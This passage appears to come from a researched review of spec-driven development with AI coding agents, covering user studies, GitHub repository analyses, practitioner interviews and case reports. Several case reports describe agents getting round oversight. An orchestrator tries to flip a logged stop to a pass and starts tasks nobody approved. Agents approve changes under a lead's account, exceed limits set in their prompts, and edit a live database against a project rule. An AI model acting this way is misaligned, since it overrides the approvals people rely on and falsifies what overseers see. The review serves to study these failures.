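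Part of TiCoder's advantage came from leaving participants fewer programs to examine. After two correct answers, they had three or four left instead of five. That would raise the success rate of a random guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%, much less than the measured improvement. Participants did not take significantly longer, and they reported less mental effort. Still, each percentage is based on only 15 attempts at small, well-defined tasks. The method also depends on users judging the tests correctly, because TiCoder discards every correct program if a user gives the wrong answer about a test.

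Concrete examples can also help people understand why requirements conflict. Engineers at Bosch, which makes safety systems for cars, use model checkers for this. These programs search a model of a system for behaviour that breaks a requirement and, if they find any, produce a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to the problem. The raw output can be hard to follow because it lists many variables and logical formulas.

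*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) compared raw verification output with a version that explained the conflict. Thirteen Bosch engineers first used the raw output to diagnose a model of an airbag system. They then used the explained version on a more complicated power steering system, in which one control channel should be in charge and the other in reserve. The explanation described the conflicting requirements in words, marked the step at which the fault appeared, and showed that the main channel was "Passive" in that step when it should have been "Master".

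With the raw output, four engineers identified all the inconsistent specifications, and four gave the right reason and a suitable repair. With the explanation, nine identified all of them, 11 gave the right reason, and nine proposed a suitable repair. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on the airbag system, although the steering system was harder, which would have reduced the improvement. The explanation named the inconsistent specifications, so the engineers could have copied that part of the answer. The increase in correct repairs is better evidence that they understood the problem.

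The comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment didn't help, perhaps because they only restated a postcondition that the reader could already see, whereas the Bosch explanation showed the engineers where the requirements failed. However, the model checker had already found the conflict, so the Bosch experiment didn't test whether the engineers could have found it themselves. A consistent set of requirements can also be wrong. In a related survey, one of Bosch's safety specialists wrote that making a flawed specification consistent brings no benefit.

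### Prose requirements and AI-written plans

These experiments used short tasks and mostly formal notation, while most specifications in today's coding tools are long prose documents. Length alone could make a reader less accurate. Kaufman and colleagues limited each participant to ten items because pilot participants began to lose attention after that. Their participants could also compare each postcondition with correct code and a written description, but a person approving a new specification often has only their own idea of what the software should do.

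Other differences favour real reviewers. They may know the product well, and they can ask colleagues or try a prototype. They may also have more reason to be careful, since mistakes in the experiments harmed nobody. A correct answer in the robot experiment earned 67 cents. Experiments on prose requirements and plans can show whether people also struggle without formal notation, but their stakes are also low.

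Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 computer engineering students to inspect requirements for two video games. One document had 40 requirements and the other 39, and about half in each had a planted "smell", meaning a sign of a possible defect. The smells included vague wording, unclear pronouns and contradictory numbers. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT's help and the other without it. The researchers scored the results with a measure called F₁, which penalises both missed smells and false alarms:

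F₁ = 2 × correct finds / (2 × correct finds + false alarms + misses)

They calculated this score for each type of smell and averaged the results. Students scored about 8% higher without ChatGPT, and using it saved no time. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this is better evidence against a large benefit than for a definite harm. The students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2025, and newer models might do better. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) reports that language models checking requirements were better at avoiding false alarms than at finding real problems. If ChatGPT had the same weakness, students who relied on it would have missed more problems.

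Session order also mattered. Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12% in their second session, while those who began with it improved by only about 7%. This fits Bainbridge's concern that people need practice to monitor automated work well. The evidence is limited because there were only 17 students in each group and two sessions.

Most of the smells were wording problems, and the students didn't have to decide whether each game was the one somebody wanted. The requirement to display "Email already registered" is clear, so an inspector looking for smells would have no reason to question it, even on a clinic's website.

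An experiment on AI-written plans more closely resembles an approval stop in a coding tool. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans each contained one planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps. Participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether they had noticed the error. Their feedback was generally less accurate on the tasks with errors than on the two without.

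Three groups of participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could continue. The first group said what the AI had assumed in a chosen step, the second said what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and the third answered both questions. A control group only clicked "Proceed". People who considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty results than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than the control group. Participants still considered the what-if question more helpful.

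The paper's further statistical analysis makes the result less certain. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, those asked about assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. The order of the four groups is also the exact reverse of their order in the raw scores, and tasks with errors appear easier instead of harder. This suggests the researchers may have coded accurate answers as inaccurate in that analysis. If they did, the adjusted result would favour asking about assumptions even over asking nothing. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that a tool can improve a review just by making people answer a question first.

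Letting people edit plans has mixed effects too. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. When users took part, they could repair faulty plans and correct mistakes along the way, which improved the results. In some tasks, however, their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also didn't align their trust with whether the agent had succeeded. He et al. suggest that plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

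Formal notation is probably not the whole problem, because people in these studies also missed faults in plain-language plans. But a plan for a news summary has about six steps, and no code is written from it. A software specification may run to many pages, with requirements that affect one another, and a mistake may not matter until someone uses an unusual feature.

Most research on AI-written requirements has measured how good they look. In *ReqBrain* (2025), evaluators couldn't reliably tell requirements written by a specially trained model from human ones. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated AI-written formal specifications about as highly as the reference versions. But most people who judged the faulty shared-elements postcondition accepted it, so a good rating doesn't show that a specification is right. Polished writing may even remove the clumsy wording that would have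 prompted a reader to look more closely.

*Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) reviewed earlier studies that compared language models with people as writers of requirements, or that fed AI-written requirements into other software. It found that none had evaluated such requirements as material for experiments with human readers. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), practitioners reported that working from specifications increased the time they spent reviewing, but review time doesn't measure how many errors they caught. Measuring that would require a long, agent-written specification with known errors, and readers who had asked for the software themselves.

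## What repositories and interviews show about specification review

The experiments measured how well people judge a specification when a researcher asks them to. They don't show how closely developers read specifications in ordinary work, or whether they also still read the code. The best evidence on both comes from Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google. They collected specifications from public GitHub repositories, interviewed 21 practitioners, and analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which were about working from specifications.

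Eight of the 21 interviewees had built and released an SDD tool. The other 13, the "tool users", worked with other people's tools or with workflows of their own. All of them volunteered, so they are probably keener on specifications than most developers. Agarwal and colleagues list which interviewees raised each point, so they can be counted. These counts are minimums, because the interviewer followed up only on topics that people brought up themselves.

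### How many projects use specifications

In July 2026 the team searched GitHub for files named spec.md or specs.md and found 470,795 of them in 73,030 repositories. Developers added 92% of these files in 2026. Kiro names its files differently, and a separate search found 32,972 Kiro requirements documents in 12,497 repositories.

These totals overstate serious use. One account that generates apps automatically produced 13,749 of the repositories, and only 923 of the 73,030 had 100 or more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Agarwal and colleagues therefore studied only repositories that used a recognised SDD tool, had at least ten stars and an open-source licence, and had at least ten commits (saved changes) to their specs. That left 266 repositories with 36,890 specs.

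The last condition gives some idea of how many projects persisted. Only about a quarter of the 1,031 repositories that met all the others had ten commits to their specs, including 13 of the 171 that used Kiro. The CASE surveys found a similar gap between having a tool and relying on it. But many of the projects in the repository sample had adopted their tools only months earlier, and a team can work from specs without publishing them.

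Even regular users don't write a spec for everything. Agarwal and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 specs from the sample. From its labels, they estimate that 82% of specs describe new features and 16.5% describe bug fixes (a spec could have more than one label). Interviewees commonly skipped specs for bugs, small tasks and one-off scripts. When a live system needed an urgent repair, one said, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". Someone who reviews only specs would therefore miss many of the changes made after a feature's release. CASE tools left the same gap, because departments also used them mostly for new projects.

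### Whether the work has moved

Practitioners reported putting more effort into planning. "Implementing the actual code is the easiest part right now," one said. Another complained that making a plan used 80% of the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. A team on Reddit found that SDD used two to three times as many tokens as prompting an agent directly and took about twice as long. These are recollections and one team's test, and the study did not measure how people divided their hours.

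More planning doesn't necessarily reduce the work of checking code. Four of the eight tool makers said that specs had made reviewing easier, but only one of the 13 tool users did. Five users and one tool maker complained that they had more to review or faced very large pull requests (proposed changes that other people can examine before they join the main code). The claim that reading a short spec replaces reading the code comes mainly from people who make the tools. One user doubted that SDD saved any time, because verifying the code "requires the same number of hours".

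In a wider search of 949 repositories, Agarwal and colleagues found 5,979 pull requests that changed a spec, and 81.2% of them also changed code. A colleague who opens a pull request that changes both sees the spec after the agent has written the code. The colleague can still reject both, but can't correct the spec before the agent acts on it. The developer who ran the agent may have approved the spec earlier, on their own computer, which would leave no trace on GitHub. The search excluded pull requests that changed only code, so it can't show what share of all code changes came with a spec.

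For ten of the 21 interviewees, oversight had moved from reviewing code to approving the spec. They then let agents implement it with little supervision, relying on tests, automated checks and other agents to catch mistakes. When agents produce "a thousand lines of changes in one operation", one of the ten said, "I'm not reading it". Seven others approved each phase of the work, and some also reviewed the code. Three designed the whole system before anyone wrote code.

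### How closely people read specifications

The ten people who then left the agents to work had the most reason to read the spec carefully. Matching the interviewees' workflows with their reading habits gives this picture:

| How the interviewee worked | Read specs in full | Read them partly | Left review mainly to agents | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the spec, then let agents work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
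| Approved each phase | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Designed the whole system first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Workflow not recorded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the ten are known to have read their specs in full. The groups are too small to compare with each other, but at least six people had largely stopped supervising the coding and were not reading specs closely instead. Their main protection was the tests, which agents also wrote in nearly every interviewee's project.

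Tool makers read more of their specs than users do. Four of the six makers whose habits are known read every spec in full. Ten of the 13 users read specs partly or left the review mainly to agents, for example by asking another model to look for gaps. Makers who test their tools mostly on their own work may therefore overestimate how much other people will check before approving a spec.

Reading only part of a specification can be sensible. One tool maker argued that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what people want, and that the rest is background for the agent. Eleven interviewees wrote or checked the acceptance criteria, defined tests themselves, or reviewed the agent's tests. Only two of them described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Agarwal and colleagues suggest from this that effort may be better spent on acceptance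 criteria than on inspecting code line by line. They may be right, but the interviews recorded how people felt about verification, not how many defects went undetected. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers who judged postconditions were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The people who read specs in full typically worked in organisations where review was a team activity. In one, requirements engineers and stakeholders reviewed the spec. In another, several people reviewed it in sections, and in a third, a technical lead had to approve it. Some of these organisations also reported the clearest benefits to communication. A product owner told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing", and another team came to depend less on its product managers and architects. In developer-only teams, the benefit was modest, and the spec added another document to read.

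This suggests that people read a spec more carefully when someone is assigned to review it and has a use for its contents. Aviation companies likewise had a regulator to satisfy. But an organisation that assigns reviewers may also have more at stake or more experienced staff, so the interviews can't show that assigning a reviewer would lead to careful reading elsewhere.

Public repositories contain little evidence that anyone besides the author reads the specs. Among specs with a recorded history, 98.3% have only one author. In 63% of the sampled repositories, one person made every change to the specs. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments on particular lines of specs. People started only 112 comment threads, about one for every 330 specs. In 210 of the repositories, nobody had left a line comment on a spec.

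Agarwal and colleagues caution that people may discuss a spec in a meeting or a chat, where GitHub has no record of it. A reviewer can also approve a pull request without commenting on any line, and some projects save specs directly without a pull request. A spec with only one author may still have had other readers. The team counted comments on specs but not on code, so the figures can't show whether people review specs less than they review code. The figures are better evidence that public discussion of specs is rare than that nobody reads them, though the interviews suggest that close reading is uncommon too.

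### What happens to the specification afterwards

In the sample, 81.5% of specs have only one recorded commit, but this is weak evidence that people rarely update specs. More than half the files are OpenSpec's archived changes, which record finished work and aren't meant to be revised. OpenSpec also moves each file when it archives it, and the commit histories that Agarwal and colleagues retrieved leave out any revisions made before the move.

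OpenSpec's "capability specs" are a better test because they are meant to describe what the system does now. About 47% of them have one commit and 30% have three or more, so people revised roughly half at least once. By comparison, 74% of Spec Kit's specs and Kiro's requirements documents have one commit. These projects had used their tools for less than a year, which left little time for specs to be revised or become outdated. OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the files in the sample, so the overall figures mostly reflect how people use that tool.

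Commit counts can't show how many specs are out of date, because a spec committed only once may still be accurate if the software hasn't changed, and four later commits may have corrected only spelling. Finding outdated specs would require checking whether the software's behaviour changed while the spec stayed the same, which Agarwal and colleagues leave to future research.

The content of the specs gives a stronger reason to expect decay. The AI model found implementation detail, meaning instructions on how to build the software, in an estimated 77.6% of specs. Three quarters of those specs named particular things in the code, such as functions, file paths or library versions. If a developer later renames a function, the part of the spec that names it becomes wrong even though the software behaves the same. The model had to quote a passage to support each label, and nearly all its quotations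 matched the documents, but the labels could still be wrong.

The guidance for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to keep implementation detail out of the spec. Six of the eight tool makers kept it out, but 11 of the 13 users put at least some in. They added it where they didn't trust the agent with a difficult part, or where the agent couldn't have known something, such as the error codes of a company's internal software. The detail may well improve the code, but it also gives a reviewer more to read that has little to do with whether the spec describes the right software.

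Fifteen of the 21 interviewees said that code and spec had diverged in their work. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the two ways this happens with a login session. If the spec requires the session to expire after 30 minutes and the agent writes code that allows 60, the mismatch is implementation drift, and the remedy is to correct the code. Specification decay occurs if the agent follows the spec but the team later decides that users need 60 minutes and changes only the code, leaving a spec that needs to be corrected.

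In both stories, the spec ends up with a value of 30 minutes and the code with 60. A test or a second agent can detect the mismatch, but somebody has to know which value the team chose. Otherwise, an agent told to make the code match the spec might undo a deliberate change, and an agent told to update the spec might write a mistake into the requirements.

Eight interviewees described drift and seven described decay; only one described both. Decay mainly troubled people who kept a lasting description of the system, because, as one said, a small change "might be related to 10 other features". Excluding OpenSpec's change records, the median repository held 19 specs and the median spec had 673 words. One spec of that length takes a few minutes to read, but reading 19 to find the sentences that a change has made false could take an hour.

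Practitioners disagreed about whether specs were worth maintaining. Ten kept their specs current, six kept a separate record of each change, and three threw specs away once the code existed. Many of Petre's developers did the same with their diagrams. The tools gave practitioners limited guidance, as Böckeler had noticed in 2025. Until June 2026, Spec Kit's documentation did not cover the choice between updating old specs and accumulating new ones.

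### Whether specifications improve the software

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said specs made agents more reliable. They described less debugging, less rework, and longer tasks completed with less supervision. But the models were improving at the same time, and one interviewee thought the gains had "largely to do with models becoming so much better". One of the Reddit teams used SDD for months and concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

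Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come less from the agent having a spec than from the developer having thought about the goal. Five interviewees said that the agent's draft had exposed gaps in their intentions. One validates each draft by asking "is that what I want?" If this explanation is right, any habit of planning before delegating should help about as much, and someone who approves a draft without reading it should gain little. To test this, the team proposes an experiment in which some developers write a spec and give it to the agent, others write one that the agent never sees, and the rest write none.

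A spec doesn't necessarily help people find faults in the finished code. In a pilot experiment described in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026), five reviewers caught about half the defects with or without an approved spec, but when they had the spec they could tie most of their findings to a requirement.

Two repository studies bear on whether better specifications lead to fewer defects. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specs, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, such as whether the requirements were complete, unambiguous and verifiable. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top-scoring third of projects and 20.4% in the bottom third. The top third also had less complex code.

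The apparently large difference in the share of bug fixes depends on how many other commits a project makes. If a project has 20 bug fixes among 100 commits and its developers add 70 feature commits, the share of fixes falls from 20% to 11.8%, even though the project has just as many bugs. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so the two groups were probably different kinds of project. Claudino and colleagues found mixed results when they measured the density of bugs and vulnerabilities. They treat the associations as ideas to test, which seems right. Their scores also measure how good the documents were, so a spec could score well even if no person read it.

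In the working paper *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?*, Hill (2026) studied 88,052 pull requests in 119 repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests), a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description. By that measure, a link to a one-line bug report might count as a specification, and a developer could add a structured description after the agent had finished the code. Hill's data can therefore help show whether changes with a written explanation have fewer defects, but they can't settle whether approving a spec in Kiro or Spec Kit prevents defects. The pull requests don't show that anyone approved a document before the coding began.

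### When a rule requires specifications

Most people in these studies chose to work from specs, but the 18 pairs of university students in *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) were required to. Each pair had one week to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines of code with coding agents. They had to write a dated spec for each part before the code, name the agent and the spec in every commit, and record all their prompts.

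The students delivered 277 specs. Agents committed 69% of them, and students declared only three as handwritten. The origin of the rest is unknown. Some requests were very short. One student wrote just "you can write the spec", and another asked for a spec for every part of the application in a single 66-word prompt.

The agents' specs looked better than those of undeclared origin. Their median length was 677 words, compared with 197, and 91% had acceptance criteria, compared with 73%. A teacher or manager who judged a spec by how complete it looked would have favoured the ones students had probably thought about least. Of the 33 students who answered a survey, 39% had never written a specification before asking an agent for code, and only a third agreed that the project's specification was truly theirs.

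The students didn't make up for this by reading the code. The median student reported reading 30% of the agents' code before committing it, and 45% reported reading a fifth or less. About half agreed that they had noticed when the agent departed from the spec. One recalled that "the tests kept passing and the features seemed to be progressing" while some specified requirements were still missing. Most said they couldn't change the code without the agent, so even a student who spotted a problem might have depended on the agent to fix it.

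The projects also show that a formal link between code and specification can mean little. Overall, 39% of the lines of code that students added came from commits that named an existing spec. The figure was 100% in one project, but the working application there had only 742 lines, and the other 99.5% of the code was filler that the application never used. The filler was generated after a student asked the agent how to reach 100,000 lines.

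Students revised only 12% of their specs after coding had begun. The assignment lasted a week and included no planned change of requirements, so they had less reason to revise than they would in a commercial project. The line target and the deadline also encouraged students to rush, and several blamed them for the lack of review. Professionals who answer to customers would probably read more. But they have deadlines too, and an organisation that requires a spec for every change could get the same well-formatted documents.

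One team had written its code without any specs. On the day the assignment was due, a student asked the agent for specs "created from the first day of commit in the repository". The team then replaced the project's history with a new one in which 22 commits added specs, three of them dated before the repository existed. Pinto and colleagues discovered this from GitHub's own log of such replacements, which the students could not edit. Someone who checked only the repository would have found dated specs and commits in the required order, and concluded that the team had specified the software first.

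## Case reports from projects run on specifications

A repository can hide how a specification came about, as the students' rewritten history did. People who describe their own projects can report details that it leaves out, such as who read the specification and what went wrong afterwards, but most of them also built the tool or workflow they are describing.

### OpenAI's million-line product

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a software product in an empty repository and decided that no person would write any of its code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo, who works at OpenAI, estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten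 times as long.

The closest thing to a specification was a repository directory of product specs, design documents, and plans with logs of progress and decisions. A file of about 100 lines pointed the agent to them. Engineers described each task in a prompt and turned user feedback into acceptance criteria. They could review the pull requests but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews, and kept revising the changes until those agents approved them.

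Reading all the code would have been a full-time job. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. A million lines spread evenly over them is about 670 lines each, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day, not counting code that Codex later replaced.

The engineers mostly checked what the product did. Manual testing soon became the bottleneck, so the team let Codex start the application, operate it through a browser and read its logs. An engineer could then ask for the application to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it did. When Codex fixed a bug, it could record one video of the failure and another of the repaired behaviour. The team also used linters, programs that check code against fixed rules, to reject code that broke the planned structure.

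The team first put all its instructions in one large file, which failed because the rules went out of date, people stopped maintaining it, and the agents couldn't tell which rules still applied. Codex also copied poor patterns from the existing code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". They later wrote their standards down as rules and had agents check for violations regularly. People can review most of the resulting clean-up changes in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't report how many bugs reached users or how closely anyone read the product specs.

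Monperrus cites this project as an industrial example of code that a team can regenerate from a lasting specification, but Lopopolo never describes regenerating the product from its documents. One of the team's recurring agents does nearly the reverse, searching for documents that no longer match how the code behaves and proposing changes to them. That could turn a mistake in the code into a requirement, as in the example of the 30-minute login session. Oversight at OpenAI seems to have moved to acceptance criteria and the running product more than to the specs.

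### A 55-page specification that its owner skimmed

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports on one change to his own product, a VS Code coding agent with 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files. Closing the panel that showed an AI request stopped the request, and much of the code relied on the panel staying open. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel without stopping the request, then reopen it later with no text lost or repeated.

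Abenhaïm explained the problem in a single prompt, down to when a stop button should appear and what clicking it should do. The agent wrote a specification that eventually ran to 55 pages, and he skimmed it.

The agent then compared the specification with the existing code in 14 separate sessions and made about 85 corrections. (The lists for some sessions were lost, and Abenhaïm counted five corrections for each of them.) The number of files the agent expected to change rose from 110 to 160. When it found nothing more to correct in a session, Abenhaïm froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code in less than two and a half hours. After repairing the errors that the compiler and the unit tests reported, it compared the code with the frozen specification in 17 more sessions, which led to 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after the agent found nothing in two sessions in a row. By then,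 nobody had reviewed the code or run the program.

It worked the first time he ran it, and he saw no bugs in about 30 further sessions. The product's older unit tests still passed. The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430 in model fees. It changed 189 files, 29 more than the specification had listed.

The repeated checks found many problems, but one session with few findings was weak evidence that few problems remained. The fifth comparison of code and specification found two problems, and the eighth found 13. The tenth to fourteenth each found three or four, and the fifteenth found ten. Earlier corrections may have introduced some of these errors. The final two sessions found nothing, which is better evidence, though a fault that the model consistently overlooks would survive any number of such sessions. A fault that appeared in one session out of 20 would also have about a 21%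 chance of staying hidden through all 30 sessions of use (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

Comparing a specification with existing code can reveal a forgotten dependency, but not that the user wants something different from what was specified. Abenhaïm faced less of this risk than most people because he had written the product, used it himself, and described the behaviour he wanted in detail. Even so, after release he changed one interface decision that he had found no reason to question in 31 rounds of checking.

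He discloses that his company makes the coding agent he used. He also published more than 1,500 pages of session logs, but the product's code is closed, so nobody else can repeat the work.

### Approval gates that the agent ran itself

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) examines a workflow that gives a person far more chances to intervene. Claude Code writes a record of the main decision, then a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user must approve each before the next stage begins. A reviewing agent checks every document against a list of defects. During coding, an orchestrator agent gives each task to another agent, which may change only the files named in that task. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator checks whether any other files have changed and is supposed to stop if they have.

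Almost all of these controls are written instructions to the same model they are meant to restrain. Abdo and Brom reviewed the records of nine features from seven of their own projects, including a Fortran solver, several Python programs and revisions of two technical books. The orchestrator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Many had harmless causes, such as a cloud-storage program touching files. The check stopped the work in only four cases. In another, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script changed the wrong row, so the original verdict remained.

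One book revision shows how an approval can end up covering more than the person agreed to. The orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors answered with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. Before the work began, the reviewing agent reported that nobody had approved the new tasks, but it could not stop them from going ahead. The orchestrator edited the tasks and started the work within two minutes, without asking the authors. When the authors saw the new figures, they objected and had the originals restored.

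On first review, the reviewing agent reported at least one defect serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 documents and in every specification. Typical findings were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Nobody checked how many of these findings were right or what the agent had missed. Despite these reviews, people still had to read the finished work. In four tasks, the agent doing the work noted that a chapter's text never mentioned two of its figures. The orchestrator copied each note into a log, but nothing happened until the authors read the chapter.

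The records show that Abdo and Brom approved documents, but not how carefully they read them. They designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code carried out the analysis under their direction. Much of what they found counts against their own design, and those findings deserve more trust than favorable ones would.

They also cite evidence that the same weakness exists elsewhere. Manji studied a financial technology start-up that had begun to require approval from someone other than a change's author. Of the 263 changes merged after that, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account, so an auditor would have seen a senior person's approval on them. Dhruv and colleagues found that agents exceeded limits set only in their prompts, in one case going through 67 rounds of revision instead of 30. A gate is therefore much more reliable if ordinary software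 enforces it and the agent cannot give the approval.

### Two small changes

Böckeler tried the tools on much smaller jobs. Kiro expanded a bug she had previously used to try out Codex into four user stories and 16 acceptance criteria. One story required a function to "handle edge cases gracefully" so that the system would remain robust. It included no specific edge cases or correct results, so a reader could approve it without deciding anything.

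Böckeler used Spec Kit to attempt a modest feature, a window that would summarise data from an existing dashboard. The agent misread its own notes and rebuilt existing classes. The notes were accurate, so reading them would not have revealed the duplicates. In other cases the agent took one of the project's standing principles too far. Böckeler never finished the feature. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI-assisted coding in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review its documents, and would have felt "much more in control".

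She had no product of her own to defend, but this is one person's informal trial of tools from September 2025. Today's agents probably make the duplication error less often.

*Why Passing Tests Can Miss a Changed Requirement* (Eisele, 2026) describes a more recent case, a shopping-cart policy that Eisele worked on with IBM's coding tool, Bob. The design document was correctly updated to change a limit from 30 days to 90, but the code still used 30. All the old tests passed, and every requirement was still linked to its tests.

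For example, suppose the policy sets how long a shop keeps an abandoned cart. The requirement and its test are both labeled CART-7, and the test creates a 31-day-old cart and checks that the shop has deleted it. Someone then changes the requirement from 30 days to 90 but leaves the code and the test alone. The test still passes because it checks the old code against the old limit, and a link checker will correctly report that CART-7 has a passing test. A test with a 60-day-old cart would expose the mismatch, because the code would delete a cart that the new policy requires the shop to keep.

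This is specification decay in reverse, because the document is up to date and the code has fallen behind. A reviewer could read the new limit carefully and approve it for good reasons without affecting what customers get. Eisele presents this as an example, not a real incident, but it is plausible.

Miller (2026), in *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development*, favours the remedy from behaviour-driven development, in which the specification is also the test. Changing 30 to 90 in that specification would make the test fail until someone updated the code. This works only if people edit the number that the test uses. If the policy also appears in a separate design document, as it did in Eisele's example, the document and the test can still differ. Miller is developing a tool of this kind, so he has a stake in the idea.

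### Looking for an approved but wrong specification in production

No published incident report appears to trace a production failure to a human-approved specification that later proved wrong. The closest cases each match only part of that description.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption program, FrodoKEM, for which an agent produced correct proofs from a faulty specification. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest of the standard's settings. Tests with known answers for the larger settings exposed the error, and there is no sign that it harmed any user. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey, writing for Salesforce, gives a hypothetical case in which an agent misreads an ambiguous requirement, the tests pass, a reviewer approves the code and the mistake reaches production.

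*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a production problem in a small concert app built with Claude. Meiklejohn told the agent that a show was on stage at that moment and the app wasn't working. Under that pressure, the agent changed the live database directly. This broke a sound project rule it already had, that all such changes must go through migrations, which are scripts that record each change.

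The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Most of the specification files on GitHub date from 2026, so there has been little time for them to cause failures and for anyone to report them. A wrong requirement also tends to produce no obvious error. If a clinic's website reveals which email addresses have accounts, nothing crashes, and a team that later notices the problem may record it as a feature request instead of an incident. Even after an outage, few companies publish who approved which requirement.

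### Amazon's outages

The best-known production failures linked to AI coding are Amazon's, though the company disputes much of the reporting. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tool, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage the previous December. The Decoder (2026) summarised the story and printed Amazon's reply.

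Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had configured access permissions wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about them. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and someone removed that reference before staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written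 code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Reports also conflict on what Amazon did next. Ars Technica carried the Financial Times story under the headline *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon denied that engineers working with AI tools faced new approval requirements. NDTV (2026), citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. These accounts could all be partly right, since a rule for every change to a critical system would cover AI-assisted changes without being specific to them. The Amazon executive in charge also wrote of adding "controlled friction" to the most important parts of the site.

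Amazon reportedly responded to these outages by putting human oversight between a finished change and the live system, which is much later than the approval of a spec. Neither Amazon nor the journalists mention a faulty specification, so the outages are not evidence that specification-first coding failed.

In the March incident, by Amazon's account, an outdated wiki misled a person through an AI tool. An outdated document can do harm long after people have stopped reading it, and a stale specification could mislead a coding agent with no person in between. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex worked in projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. When the researchers added no correction, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

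### What the successful projects had in common

The OpenAI product and Abenhaïm's refactoring are the clearest successes, and both depended on checks against something other than the specification. OpenAI had a running application, a set of enforced rules about structure, and hundreds of users. Abenhaïm had existing code, an older set of tests, and his own daily use. He also describes an even larger project, in which up to 64 Claude agents translated the 535,496 lines of the JavaScript tool Bun from one programming language to another in 11 days. The translation had to pass a test suite that existed before the work began and contained a million individual checks. Those tests defined what the program must do far more exactly than a prose document could, and they worked without anyone having to read them.

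In both of the main successes, the people directing the agents also knew what they wanted and could try the result at once. A contractor who builds from a client's document has neither advantage. The teams had also done a lot of work beforehand. Abenhaïm's agent runs with about 250,000 characters of standing instructions, most of them written in response to earlier failures, and Lopopolo warns that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. Mistakes were also less serious in these projects, an internal test product and an editor extension, than they would be in a payment system.

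The list does not include close human reading of the specification. Abenhaïm skimmed his, and Lopopolo credits the tooling and the feedback from the running product. So these projects are evidence that agents can build large, working software without human code review, but they offer little evidence that people kept it safe by reading specifications instead.

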